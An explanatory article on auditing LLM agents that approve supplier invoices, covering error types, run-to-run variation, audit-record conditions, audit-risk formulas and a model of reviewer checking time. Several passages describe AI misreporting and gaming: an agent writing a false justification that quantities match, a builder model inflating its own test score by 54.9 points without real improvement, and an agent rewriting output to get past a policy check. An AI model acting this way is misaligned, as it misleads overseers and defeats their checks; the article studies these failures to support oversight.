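# Auditability of AI systems in enterprise deployment and the risk of undetected errors

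## What a company deploys and who has to check it

A large language model is a program that responds to text by repeatedly computing which fragment of text is likely to come next. Companies build these models into software that answers customers, summarises contracts, and sorts and approves bills. Mistakes in older business software mostly came from written rules that people could look up, but a language model has no such rulebook, and its wrong answers tend to read as well as its right ones. The people responsible for the work therefore need evidence of what the system did. Auditability is, roughly, how much trustworthy evidence of this kind a system provides. The amount needed depends on what the company has deployed and who is checking it.

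### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical manufacturer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. It handles them with an accounts-payable agent, a system in which a language model can call other software and act on the results. The agent reads each invoice, finds and compares the matching purchase order, and either approves the invoice for payment or holds it for a person to review. Companies already automate this kind of work. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders as an example of what companies automate with language models. The volume is also realistic. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* gives a limit of 500 invoices a day for the agent sold with its Business Central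 accounting software, which is 10,000 over twenty working days.

Microsoft's product is designed more cautiously than the invented one. It prepares drafts and, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, never posts an invoice without a person's approval. The overview lists purchase-order matching as unsupported, but Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added it, along with three-way matching of invoice, order and delivery receipt. Other designs automate more. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, detecting duplicates and making payments.

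### The path of one invoice

The user of this agent is, in effect, a supplier who emails a PDF invoice rather than typing a question. The software picks up the email from a mailbox, and a text-recognition program, often separate from the language model, turns the page image into characters and fields. The software then inserts the invoice into a prompt template, a standing text that specifies what counts as a match, how large a price difference to tolerate and what form the answer must take. It also searches the company's files and adds the documents it retrieves to the prompt, such as the order, the contract and the payment policy.

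The model receives all of this as one long text. Its output may include a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as a database query for order 7731. Ordinary code runs the query and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this as a repeating cycle in which the system's state yields an output, the output becomes an action, the action returns an observation, and the observation changes the state.

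The harness is the code that runs the cycle. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs, how to recover from failures and when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also lists ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to the model, and an auditable record of what happened. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides whether such a record exists. At the end of the cycle, the agent marks the invoice "approve" or "hold" and adds a sentence or two explaining why. A human approver may review it before money moves, and the company chooses how many approvals are reviewed. The final part is the downstream record, the ledger entry and payment instruction used to prepare the month-end accounts.

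How these parts are put together matters a great deal, even when the same model does the building. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models build agents for business tasks, including reviewing supplier invoices against contracts and policy and flagging anomalies. The score for each of 60 test cases was the lowest among three independently built agents. Invoice agents built by Claude Opus 5 averaged 97% when the model worked in the researchers' own build software, 82% when it worked in Anthropic's coding tool, and 26% when it worked in the researchers' software with added instructions to write its own tests and improve the agent against them. These scores measure how well the model builds agents and are only weak evidence of invoice accuracy in live use.

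No single organisation controls the whole path. The usual division looks like this:

| Part | Who usually controls it | What can change without the accounts-payable team |
|---|---|---|
| User or trigger | The sender of the invoice | Layout, number of attachments |
| Prompt template | Software supplier, or the company's engineers | Wording, with a new release |
| Retrieved documents | The company, across several departments | A new policy, an amended order |
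| Model | Model vendor | Version, hardware, grouping of requests |
| Tool calls | The company's systems, through the supplier's connectors | Live data, permissions, timeouts |
| Harness | Software supplier, or the company's engineers | Retry and stopping rules, what it records |
| Human approver | The company | Staffing, workload |
| Downstream record | The company, inside bought accounting software | Format and retention, with a new release |

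A company that buys a finished product controls fewer parts of the system than one that builds its own. With the Payables Agent, Microsoft supplies the text recognition, the instructions, the harness, the accounting software and the service that hosts the model, while the customer sets permissions and maintains the supplier list and the chart of accounts. Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A company that builds and operates its own AI is fully responsible for it. One that customises a vendor's AI has a limited view of the underlying model, and updates may change the system unexpectedly. A company that uses public tools has little control over how they are used or changed.

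### Four ways to be wrong

The simplest error is a misread amount, such as when the PDF shows €1,480.00 and the agent records €14,800.00. If the purchase order has a fixed price, the comparison will probably expose the error. If it is an open order for maintenance work billed by the hour, there may be nothing to compare the amount against.

An invented match is worse because the comparison itself failed. For example, the agent may report that an invoice belongs to order 7731 when no such order exists, or when order 7731 covers a different delivery from the same supplier. Ordinary code in the harness can catch the first error by looking up the order number, but it will miss the second because the order exists.

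The agent can also read everything correctly but leave something out of its justification. For example, a supplier bills for 500 units, the warehouse receives 460, and the agent mentions neither number, although both were in its prompt. A reviewer who reads only the justification will see no sign of this omitted discrepancy.

An agent can also apply its procedure correctly and still make an error because the procedure is out of date. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a synthetic case in which an agent handles a $45,000 consulting invoice. Its written procedure, last modified in January 2024, sends anything below $50,000 through standard approval, but since October 2024 company policy has required procurement review for professional services above $25,000. The agent follows the procedure and recommends standard approval, and internal audit flags the invoice after payment. The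 agent also passes over a procurement review flag in the supplier's database record and a pending approval on the order, because the old procedure did not require it to check them.

In all four examples, the company pays money it shouldn't, but an agent can also hold an invoice it should have paid. The company is more likely to hear about a held invoice, because an unpaid supplier will ask about it, while an overpaid one may not report the error.

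### Why the errors are hard to see

A conventional program that expects an order number and finds an empty field will typically stop or raise an error that somebody has to clear. A language model can produce a continuation for any input, even an empty field, and usually does so in good prose. In Zhao and colleagues' case, all five tool calls succeeded, so software that watches for failed calls would not have flagged a problem. Microsoft similarly warns customers that the agent's suggestions are clearly written but can contain inaccurate supplier matches and account classifications. A human clerk's muddled or hesitant note often hints at trouble, but a model can justify an invented match in the same grammar and tone as a real one.

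Designers can make AI systems stop in some cases of uncertainty. Microsoft's agent, for example, asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier with confidence. This safeguard works only when the system detects uncertainty, and in the outdated-procedure case it detected none. COSO concludes more generally that companies should treat outputs as claims that need validation.

Repeating the question is of limited use as a test because the same invoice can get a different answer the second time. At each step the model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and a decoder picks one, often by a pseudo-random draw. In such a draw, each token's chance is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score divided by a setting called the temperature. If the choice is between "approve" and "hold", and "approve" scores one point higher, the decoder picks "approve"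 about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes its output nearly repeatable, but not completely. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A vendor's servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of summation depends on the batch. When two tokens almost tie, a last-digit difference can decide which one the model picks. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) rules out the effect of other requests by sending each one alone, and examines another cause. Servers reuse stored computation for text they have already processed, which changes how much of the request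 they compute in one pass. A company using a hosted model cannot control its batching or hardware, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, and some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero at all.

How much this matters depends on the invoice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. So clear-cut invoices should mostly get the same answer each time, but borderline ones may not, and those are where a checker would most want a stable answer.

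Much of the variation between runs comes from outside the model. A buyer amends the order, a search returns a newer contract, or a database query times out and the harness tries another route. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot keep a database row from changing. Anyone who needs to know what the agent did with an invoice on Monday therefore needs the record from that day, because running the invoice again on Friday won't show it.

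### Who checks, and what they need to see

The line reviewer works in accounts payable and checks individual invoices before they are paid. The reviewer needs to see the PDF, the order and the delivery receipt next to the values the agent extracted, and needs enough time to compare them. Microsoft's agent shows how many fields need attention and gives a short reason for each. This speeds up the review and also steers it towards the fields where the agent had low confidence.

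The error rate is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The detection rate is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer catches before the company acts on them. An escaped error is a wrong decision that passes review and goes into use, such as an overpayment that reaches the supplier's bank.

Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that gives independent assurance over controls, reports directly to the board, and by design has unrestricted access to internal information. This description also applies well beyond AI developers. To audit the invoice agent, internal auditors need records of every decision, including the approvals that no person opened. They also need the history of the settings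 and the invoices that never reached the agent, since Microsoft's product skips any email with more than ten attachments. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what a bank would have to find after its chatbot gave bad mortgage advice: the model version then in service, the prompt templates and generation settings, who approved the deployment, and any emergency fixes. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads in many companies. Gartner reports that 83% of audit leaders call AI governance a priority for 2026 and 34% feel confident they can address it.

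Independent checks matter because a builder's own tests can overstate improvement. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' runs, a model was building the invoice-review agent, and its own test score rose by 54.9 points while the score on unseen cases did not change. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) similarly objects that when agents review themselves, the second look has the same blind spots as the first. It proposes separate critic models, from other vendors, with the power to reject work. That may well help, but internal audit then has to examine the critics too.

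The external auditor, who works for an outside accounting firm, gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. One wrong invoice seldom affects that opinion, so the auditor tests whether the control over payments worked all year. The evidence required depends on whether the company relies on the AI, as COSO defines reliance. If a manager approves postings based only on the AI's match, the company relies on the AI and should keep the prompt, configuration and model version, a rationale for its sampling, and a record of how it resolved exceptions. If a person redoes the match on all items or a sample and documents the result, the company does not rely on the AI in COSO's sense, and the evidence can be proportionately lighter. Some evidence may also be gone by the time of the audit. Microsoft gives customers a timeline of each step its agent took, but only Microsoft staff can open the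 underlying prompts and responses, in answer to a support request. Microsoft stores them for 20 days, so an auditor who tests March transactions the following January will not find them.

A supervisor or regulator is the furthest removed from individual invoices. It wants proof that an outsider can verify, showing that the company knows what it runs and can account for it. Ojewale and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to log events automatically so that regulators can check whether a system kept to its intended purpose. An agent that pays suppliers is unlikely to count as high-risk, while one that decides on loans is much more likely to.

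## What auditability means and what it does not

These checkers need different evidence, so a system can serve one well and another badly. Auditability is the degree to which a system produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish what it did, whether that was right, and who was responsible. The audit record is the stored part of that evidence: inputs, actions, versions and approvals. A log is one form of audit record.

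*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the source of much of this wording, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who is responsible for any violation. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this determination possible, and auditing is the work of making it. A company can have an auditable invoice agent that nobody audits, or send auditors to an agent whose records are too sparse to support any conclusion.

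### One run or a whole lifetime

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more broadly, as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout development, testing, deployment and maintenance. Nian and colleagues' definition concerns reconstructing a single execution, such as the handling of one invoice from email to payment, and does not specify who does this.

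The word "lifecycle" adds to the confusion because the two groups use it differently. Verma and colleagues mean the life of the system, while Nian and colleagues mean the phases of one run, including retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues criticise the audit trail proposed by Ojewale and colleagues because it records events such as the start of fine-tuning or the completion of a deployment but not the tool calls of a working agent. A company could have excellent records of how it chose and tested its invoice agent and still be unable to say what happened to one payment in March. It could also be able to trace that payment but have no record of how it chose or tested the agent.

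An earlier scheme split the object of an audit into three layers. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, proposed separate audits of the model's provider, the model, and the products that other firms build on it:

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's quality management, division of responsibility and development records | Staff, facilities, documents, training data |
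| Model | Capabilities and limits after initial training and before release, such as robustness and truthfulness | The model's parameters and its training data |
| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, and how it affects people before and after launch | Often only inputs, outputs and public documentation |

The results from each layer inform the others. A model audit might find that a model handles tables badly, and an application audit would then check whether the invoice product accounts for that. The provider uses records from products in use for the next redesign.

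Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits for the firms that build applications but decided against it because those firms are many and scattered. That leaves a gap for the invoice agent, whose builders decide what the harness records. The application audit's review of monitoring plans is the closest the scheme comes to examining that decision.

### What auditability is not

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and decision process. The 2026 survey *Tracing the Data Trail* sets a demanding standard for language models. The provider must disclose the parameters, and users must be able to observe the filters, tool calls and token scores. A customer of a hosted model cannot meet that standard but may still have complete records of every invoice.

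Explainability means making a system's workings understandable to people. Verma and colleagues treat transparency and explainability as helpful to auditability, but hold that an auditor can assess a system that is not inherently transparent or explainable.

In practice, observability is closest to auditability because its tools also produce logs. These tools give developers traces of model calls and tool use for debugging. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that such tools typically cover a single application stack. A trace that helps an engineer find a slow database query may not record who approved a payment.

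Auditability is also different from accuracy. Suppose one agent gets 1 invoice in 1,000 wrong and keeps no records, while another gets 50 in 1,000 wrong and records everything. The first agent is more accurate, but its owner cannot show that. The second agent's owner can find the 50 errors if someone checks the records.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor should be able to conclude at the end. A full verdict names an action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each of those five parts needs its own condition:

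| Condition | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases observed; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Checkable policy | Can the record settle whether the system complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide |
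| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person or system that started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

The condition has two measures, coverage and fidelity, because they catch different faults. Suppose paying an invoice takes eight relevant actions, and reconstructing each one requires five fields: the tool, its inputs, its result, the time and the caller. A log that records only the tool and the time for all eight actions scores 100% for coverage but 40% for fidelity, and nobody can reconstruct any of the actions from it. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

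In the paper's example of missing context, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only that the email was sent, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from an attempt to get around the check. The record of who was responsible can also be lost when one agent delegates to another, which then calls outside software, because the log may name only the agent that made the last call.

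An execution counts as auditable when the measures pass thresholds that the company sets. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on setting them, and have not yet measured all five conditions together on one deployed system. Auditability also depends on which rules the auditor wants to check. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) treats verifiability as a relation between the authority a system exercises and the evidence its operator retains for a given audit standard. On that view, a log could be adequate for an agent that drafts payments but not for one that sends them.

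### How one missing field defeats a rule

The checkable-policy condition comes with a formal proposition. Let π be a rule that a computer can check, and let L be the audit record. If a field that π needs is missing from every recorded step that could help decide the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning that the record is not enough to determine whether the system complied.

Suppose the manufacturer requires prior approval for payments above $10,000. To check compliance, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, the approval and the time of approval. The log shows a payment of $14,800 to a maintenance contractor at 09:14 on 10 March and the name of the manager who approved it, but not when she approved it. She may have done so on 9 March, or on 12 March, when somebody noticed that the approval was missing. The log would be the same in either case, so the auditor can't tell from it whether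 the payment complied with the policy. Recording more events would help only if one of them showed whether the approval came before the payment.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result. Their proof is short because it treats a rule as decidable only when the record supplies every required field, which is stricter than necessary. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) let each fact in a log be true, false or unknown, then check whether the unknown facts matter. The payment rule amounts to "the payment is $10,000 or less, or approval came first". For a $3,000 invoice, the first half is true, so the payment complies whatever the approval time was.

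If 600 of the month's 10,000 invoices exceed $10,000 and their approvals were all recorded without a time, an auditor can settle 9,400 cases from the log but not the other 600, which are the only payments the rule was written to control. The method of Garg and colleagues would list those 600 as unanswered questions, which the auditor could try to answer from the email archive. The only facts that new evidence can change are those the record left unknown.

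The summary measure can hide an important gap. If the company has ten rules and the record shows whether nine of them were followed, the score is 90%, even when the tenth rule applies to the largest payments.

A missing approval entry can mean either that nobody approved the payment or that somebody did and the software failed to record it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires records to distinguish missing evidence of an event from evidence that the event did not happen. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure cannot by itself make this distinction for phases of a run. Their follow-up, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), checks completeness separately from integrity and requires prior authorisation to be tied to the details of the action. Without those details, if a manager approved $1,480 and the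 amount was misread as $14,800, a log with only an "approved" flag would suggest that she had approved the larger amount.

### Four hard cases

A simple scoring formula with no logs is easy to explain but hard to audit. Suppose a company gives an invoice three points for a new supplier and three for an amount above $5,000, and holds any invoice with six. Anyone can apply the formula to a given invoice and check the result against policy. But without records, nobody can tell which scores it produced in March, which version was running, or whether a clerk overrode it. An auditor with the old invoices could recompute the scores, but that would only show what the system should have done.

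Reading a formula may also fail to reveal its effects. Verma and colleagues describe a risk profile that DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used between 2012 and 2023 when verifying grants. The profile used three factors that look neutral: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. DUO gave outside auditors data and documents, and they found that the profile indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The formula was simple enough to read, but the auditors needed the data on students to find the discrimination. The government later announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

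When a model is opaque but its logs are complete, an auditor can compare every approved invoice with its order and delivery receipt, count the errors, check the $10,000 rule and trace each approval to a person. She can't establish why the model chose "approve", so she has less basis for predicting how it will treat an unfamiliar kind of invoice. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) likewise holds that hidden reasoning may influence an agent but can support a claim only if its effect appears in an observable action or output.

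COMPAS is a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Its developer kept the formula secret, but in 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared scores with outcomes. They reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues cite the case as an example of both an audit and failed auditability. Both descriptions fit, because outsiders could audit the pattern of results but a defendant could not challenge the basis of an individual score.

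The third case is a complete log that contains a false reason. In the earlier example, where a supplier billed for 500 units but the warehouse received 460, the agent might write that "quantities agree with the delivery receipt". A hash chain makes later changes to the record detectable, but it doesn't check whether that sentence was true when written. An auditor can prove that the agent wrote it, and can prove it false if the record includes the receipt. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) matches each mechanism, such as a hash or a signature, with the claims it can support and the assumptions behind them.

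Auditing a decision is harder when the stated reason is factually correct but did not drive the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, states that a decision is "only as auditable as its stated basis". Its test checks whether assessments and reasons are consistent with the candidate's résumé and the permissions in force, not whether they reflect the model's internal computation. Similarly, an invoice auditor can check a reason against the documents but cannot establish from the log alone that the reason caused the decision.

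Finally, records may be enough to verify a decision that nobody can reproduce. As the previous section explained, running Monday's invoice again on Friday may give a different answer. *Brain API* (2026) describes a system that stores its candidate actions, their ranking and the policy results, and chooses the top-ranked candidate that passed policy. Its developers rederived the choice in 10 of 10 decisions from the stored record alone, without the original inputs or the software that made the decision. Ten decisions is a small sample, and the check confirms only that each choice followed from the recorded ranking, not that the ranking was good.

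*NovaFabric* (2026) sets a stricter standard for audit-grade evidence, which includes the ability to replay a recorded run under controlled conditions. That seems too strict for deciding whether Monday's payment complied with policy, since an auditor can determine this from the records alone. Replay is necessary for finding out what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether the agent would have held the invoice under a tighter price tolerance.

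### Whether five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues claim that exactly five conditions are needed. They argue that none is redundant, because each can fail while the others hold, and that every proposed sixth either belongs under one of the five or is a constraint on how to design an audit. They place timeliness under checkable policy, because they already measure the delay before a violation becomes detectable, and interpretability largely under the quality of recorded actions. They call privacy a constraint because it limits what a company may collect.

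The first part is persuasive for a full verdict, but many audits need less. An auditor can establish that the agent paid an invoice twice without knowing who was responsible. The second part depends on the form of the verdict, which the authors chose. They admit they have no formal proof of completeness.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) adapts the framework to a different unit of analysis, claims based on safety tests, and arrives at eight classes of property instead of five. It splits some of the original conditions and adds others, including whether the evidence is sufficient for the specific claim and does not merely describe the run. The new classes serve another purpose, so they do not refute the original five, but they suggest that the number of classes depends on the question being asked.

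Independence is a stronger candidate for a sixth condition. Verma and colleagues include it in their definition, but none of the five measures tests for it. A single vendor could supply the agent, keep the log and provide the model that reviews it, and still score well on all five. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who pays and instructs each party, whether the auditing system shares a model lineage with the system it audits, and where the evidence came from. Nian and colleagues could reply that independence is a property of the audit and not of the system, which would be a fair but incomplete answer.

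That reply works less well for access. Their definition requires a system to expose its evidence, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. Yet the five measures start from a record and don't test whether the auditor can open it. For example, customers of Microsoft's invoice agent cannot open the underlying prompts and responses themselves, which creates a problem for their auditors that perfect scores on all five measures would not reveal.

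### Whether the judgement was sound

A more basic objection is that a record of an agent's actions does not show whether the agent judged well. The trade publication TechTarget notes that dashboards can show that an agent completed a step, but not whether it should have. In the case of the outdated procedure, a flawless log would have shown the agent fully complying with the wrong instructions.

Nian and colleagues accept part of this. Their framework handles only structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and leaves out rules that require interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Garg and colleagues found the same limit in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Some of its clauses depend on beliefs or purposes, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious, and a log cannot settle those without human input. They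 estimated that a computer could check every element of only 17 of the 84 clauses on transmitting information, and at least 80% of the elements in another 24.

Asking the model to record its reasoning does not remove the limit. *RAudit* (2026) tested a method for auditing models' reasoning without access to the correct answers. Some models produced arguments with clear variables and coherent steps that led to the same biased conclusions as before. Checking the reasoning process can expose a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps, but it cannot correct an argument that is biased throughout.

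The objection is right about what the five conditions certify, but records are still relevant to judgement. If a record includes the material behind a decision, someone else can often judge that decision again. TechTarget calls this a decision trail, and its list includes the evidence available, the parts the AI summarised or ranked, what the human reviewer saw, and what that person changed. For the short delivery, that means keeping the receipt alongside the agent's justification, so that a reviewer can check one against the other and find the missing 40 units.

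## Why harder inspection lets more errors through

A reviewer finds the missing 40 units only if she opens the delivery receipt, and every receipt she opens takes paid time. Auditors of company accounts have worked under the same constraint for decades, and their standard model partly applies to AI systems.

### The auditor's model and where it stops fitting

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts containing a material misstatement, one large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Textbooks write it as a product:

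audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an account is to misstatement before any controls apply. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss a misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it too. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures miss a misstatement and the risk that tests of individual transactions miss it. In its example, inherent risk is at its maximum, controls miss half of misstatements, and analytical procedures miss 30% of those the controls miss. To keep total risk at 5%, the transaction tests may miss no more than a third of the misstatements that remain.

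The invoice agent fits this pattern. Suppose the language model misjudges 8% of invoices and automatic lookups in the harness miss five in eight of those errors. The agent's error rate is then 5%. If the reviewer misses half of the errors that reach her, 2.5% of invoices contain escaped errors, or 250 of the month's 10,000.

The analogy is limited in several ways. Audit risk concerns a single opinion on a set of accounts, whereas the company cares about the running total of small errors. Under AS 1101, auditors must also work harder when the risk of misstatement is higher, so that detection risk is lower. An accounts-payable team has no such rule, and may check less when it should check more.

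Multiplying the risks also assumes that the layers fail independently. AS 2315 describes the risks as independent and warns that the model is not a complete mathematical formula. The assumption is weaker still when one AI system checks another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of ten language models acting as judges and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. If two AI checkers each miss 20% of 500 wrong invoices, 20 errors get past both if the misses are independent, but 100 do if both miss the same invoices.

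Leslie (1984) raised an older objection to the product itself in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*. The product gives the chance that an error exists and every check misses it, but an auditor whose checks found nothing needs the chance that an error exists given that result. In one of Leslie's examples, where an error is 75% likely at the outset, the first number is 2.25% and the second is 8.3%. The difference hardly matters for a single invoice with a 5% chance of error and a reviewer who catches 83% of errors, where the numbers are 0.85% and 0.88%, but it matters a lot for a claim that a whole month's payments are free of errors.

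### The argument and its objections

The auditor's model treats detection risk as something the auditor sets. The argument about auditability concerns what happens when people choose how much to check and pay for it in time:

1. Deployed systems make errors.
2. Finding an error takes evidence and time.
3. Poor auditability raises the time it takes.
4. People under cost pressure then check less, or find less in the time they have.
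5. So more errors escape.

Some AI systems err too rarely or too harmlessly to justify review. Alexiou (2024) notes in *AI Risk and Mitigation* that 99% accuracy may be inadequate in one application, while 60% may be satisfactory in another, such as suggesting films.

The effort of finding errors is easy to underestimate because it is spread across many people. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that in scientific publishing, an author structures an argument once while every later reader has to reconstruct it. A line reviewer, an internal auditor and an external auditor who examine the same invoice likewise each repeat the work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) claims that checking a research agent's output manually afterwards can easily take more effort than generating it. It also reports the objection that continuous verification adds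 delay and computation, and replies that small delays prevent much longer clean-ups. Whether that is true depends on how often the output is wrong. Reviewers with enough time and evidence can still miss errors. AS 2315 warns that an auditor can examine every item and fail to recognise a misstatement in a document she has read.

Some direct evidence suggests that checking takes longer when tools are opaque. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers were observed thinking aloud as they worked. All 15 developed workarounds for the tools' opacity, including extra manual verification, and these sometimes took a lot of time.

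Showing reviewers more material can make them faster without making them better at finding errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants worked faster with three retrieved passages than with the full article, and were about as accurate. They also worked faster with a language model's explanation, but caught fewer errors. A genuine quotation can also mislead reviewers. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives an example in which the question asks for a paper's publication year and a passage citing a different paper happens to give the same answer. The important quantity is therefore the time a reviewer needs to find an error that is present, which this reference calls inspection time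 (κ, or kappa).

Harder inspection does not always lead people to check less. The researchers in the think-aloud study responded to opacity by checking more. People also may not use better evidence when they get it. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer to evidence in the source. They trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but their edits were much the same. *PaperTrail* attributes this to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface.

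### How long a careful reviewer checks

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that puts numbers on these choices. The paper is by an independent researcher and has not been through peer review, but the mathematics at its core comes from Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy in the 1940s on searching for targets. If an error is present, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

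s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, she finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. The returns diminish because she finds the same proportion of the remaining errors in each further minute.

Repairing an error she finds costs R minutes. An error she misses costs c minutes later on, and someone else may bear that cost. If the system's error rate is q, the expected cost of handling one output is

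V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

The best checking time balances one more minute of work against what it is likely to find. That minute finds an error with probability q × e^(−V/κ)/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute. The share of outputs still carrying an undetected error at that point is

q† = κ/(c − R)

If the initial error rate q is above this threshold, q†, she should check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm, and errors escape at the rate q†. If q is below the threshold, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, so she should not check, and every error escapes. The escape rate is therefore the smaller of q and q†.

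The derivation assumes that each output has at most one error that matters, that repairs succeed, that the reviewer knows the true error rate, and that she decides in advance how long to spend checking.

For the invoice agent, we assume an error rate of 5%, 10 minutes for each repair, and 600 minutes (ten hours) to unwind each wrong payment. The table shows the best policy as inspection gets harder. Total time includes checking, repairs and the later work of dealing with escaped errors.

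| Inspection time κ (minutes) | Threshold q† | Best checking time (minutes) | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 10,000 | Total cost per invoice (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85% | 8.9 | 83% | 85 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 10.8 | 66% | 169 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 7.8 | 32% | 339 | 28.3 |
| 40 | 6.8% | 0 | 0% | 500 | 30.0 |

As κ rises from 5 to 20, escaped errors quadruple, although checking time falls by only about a minute. Most of the increase occurs because the reviewer finds fewer errors in the same amount of time. If she kept checking for 8.9 minutes at κ = 20, 321 errors would still escape, compared with 339 when she shortens her checking.

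The model is also consistent with the researchers who checked more. As κ increases, the best checking time rises to a peak of about 10.9 minutes at a κ of about 10.9, then falls to zero at κ = 29.5. At the peak, the reviewer works longer than she did at κ = 5, yet 184 errors get through instead of 85. A manager who sees staff spending more time on review could easily mistake this for better control.

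### Reviewers with less time or less at stake

These figures are for a company that pays for all worthwhile checking. At κ = 5, that is about 1,480 hours a month, or nine full-time reviewers. A company with four reviewers can spend 3.8 minutes on each invoice, and those reviewers miss 232 errors at κ = 5 and 413 at κ = 20.

The reviewer may also care less about an escaped error than the company does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which presents the closest published model, centers on this difference. In the model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. She chooses what is best for her, but the institution typically loses more than she does from a failure. Suppose the reviewer acts as if a wrong payment took up 300 minutes, because another department handles half the clean-up. At κ = 5 she checks for 5.3 minutes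 instead of 8.9, and 172 errors escape. At κ = 20 she does not check at all.

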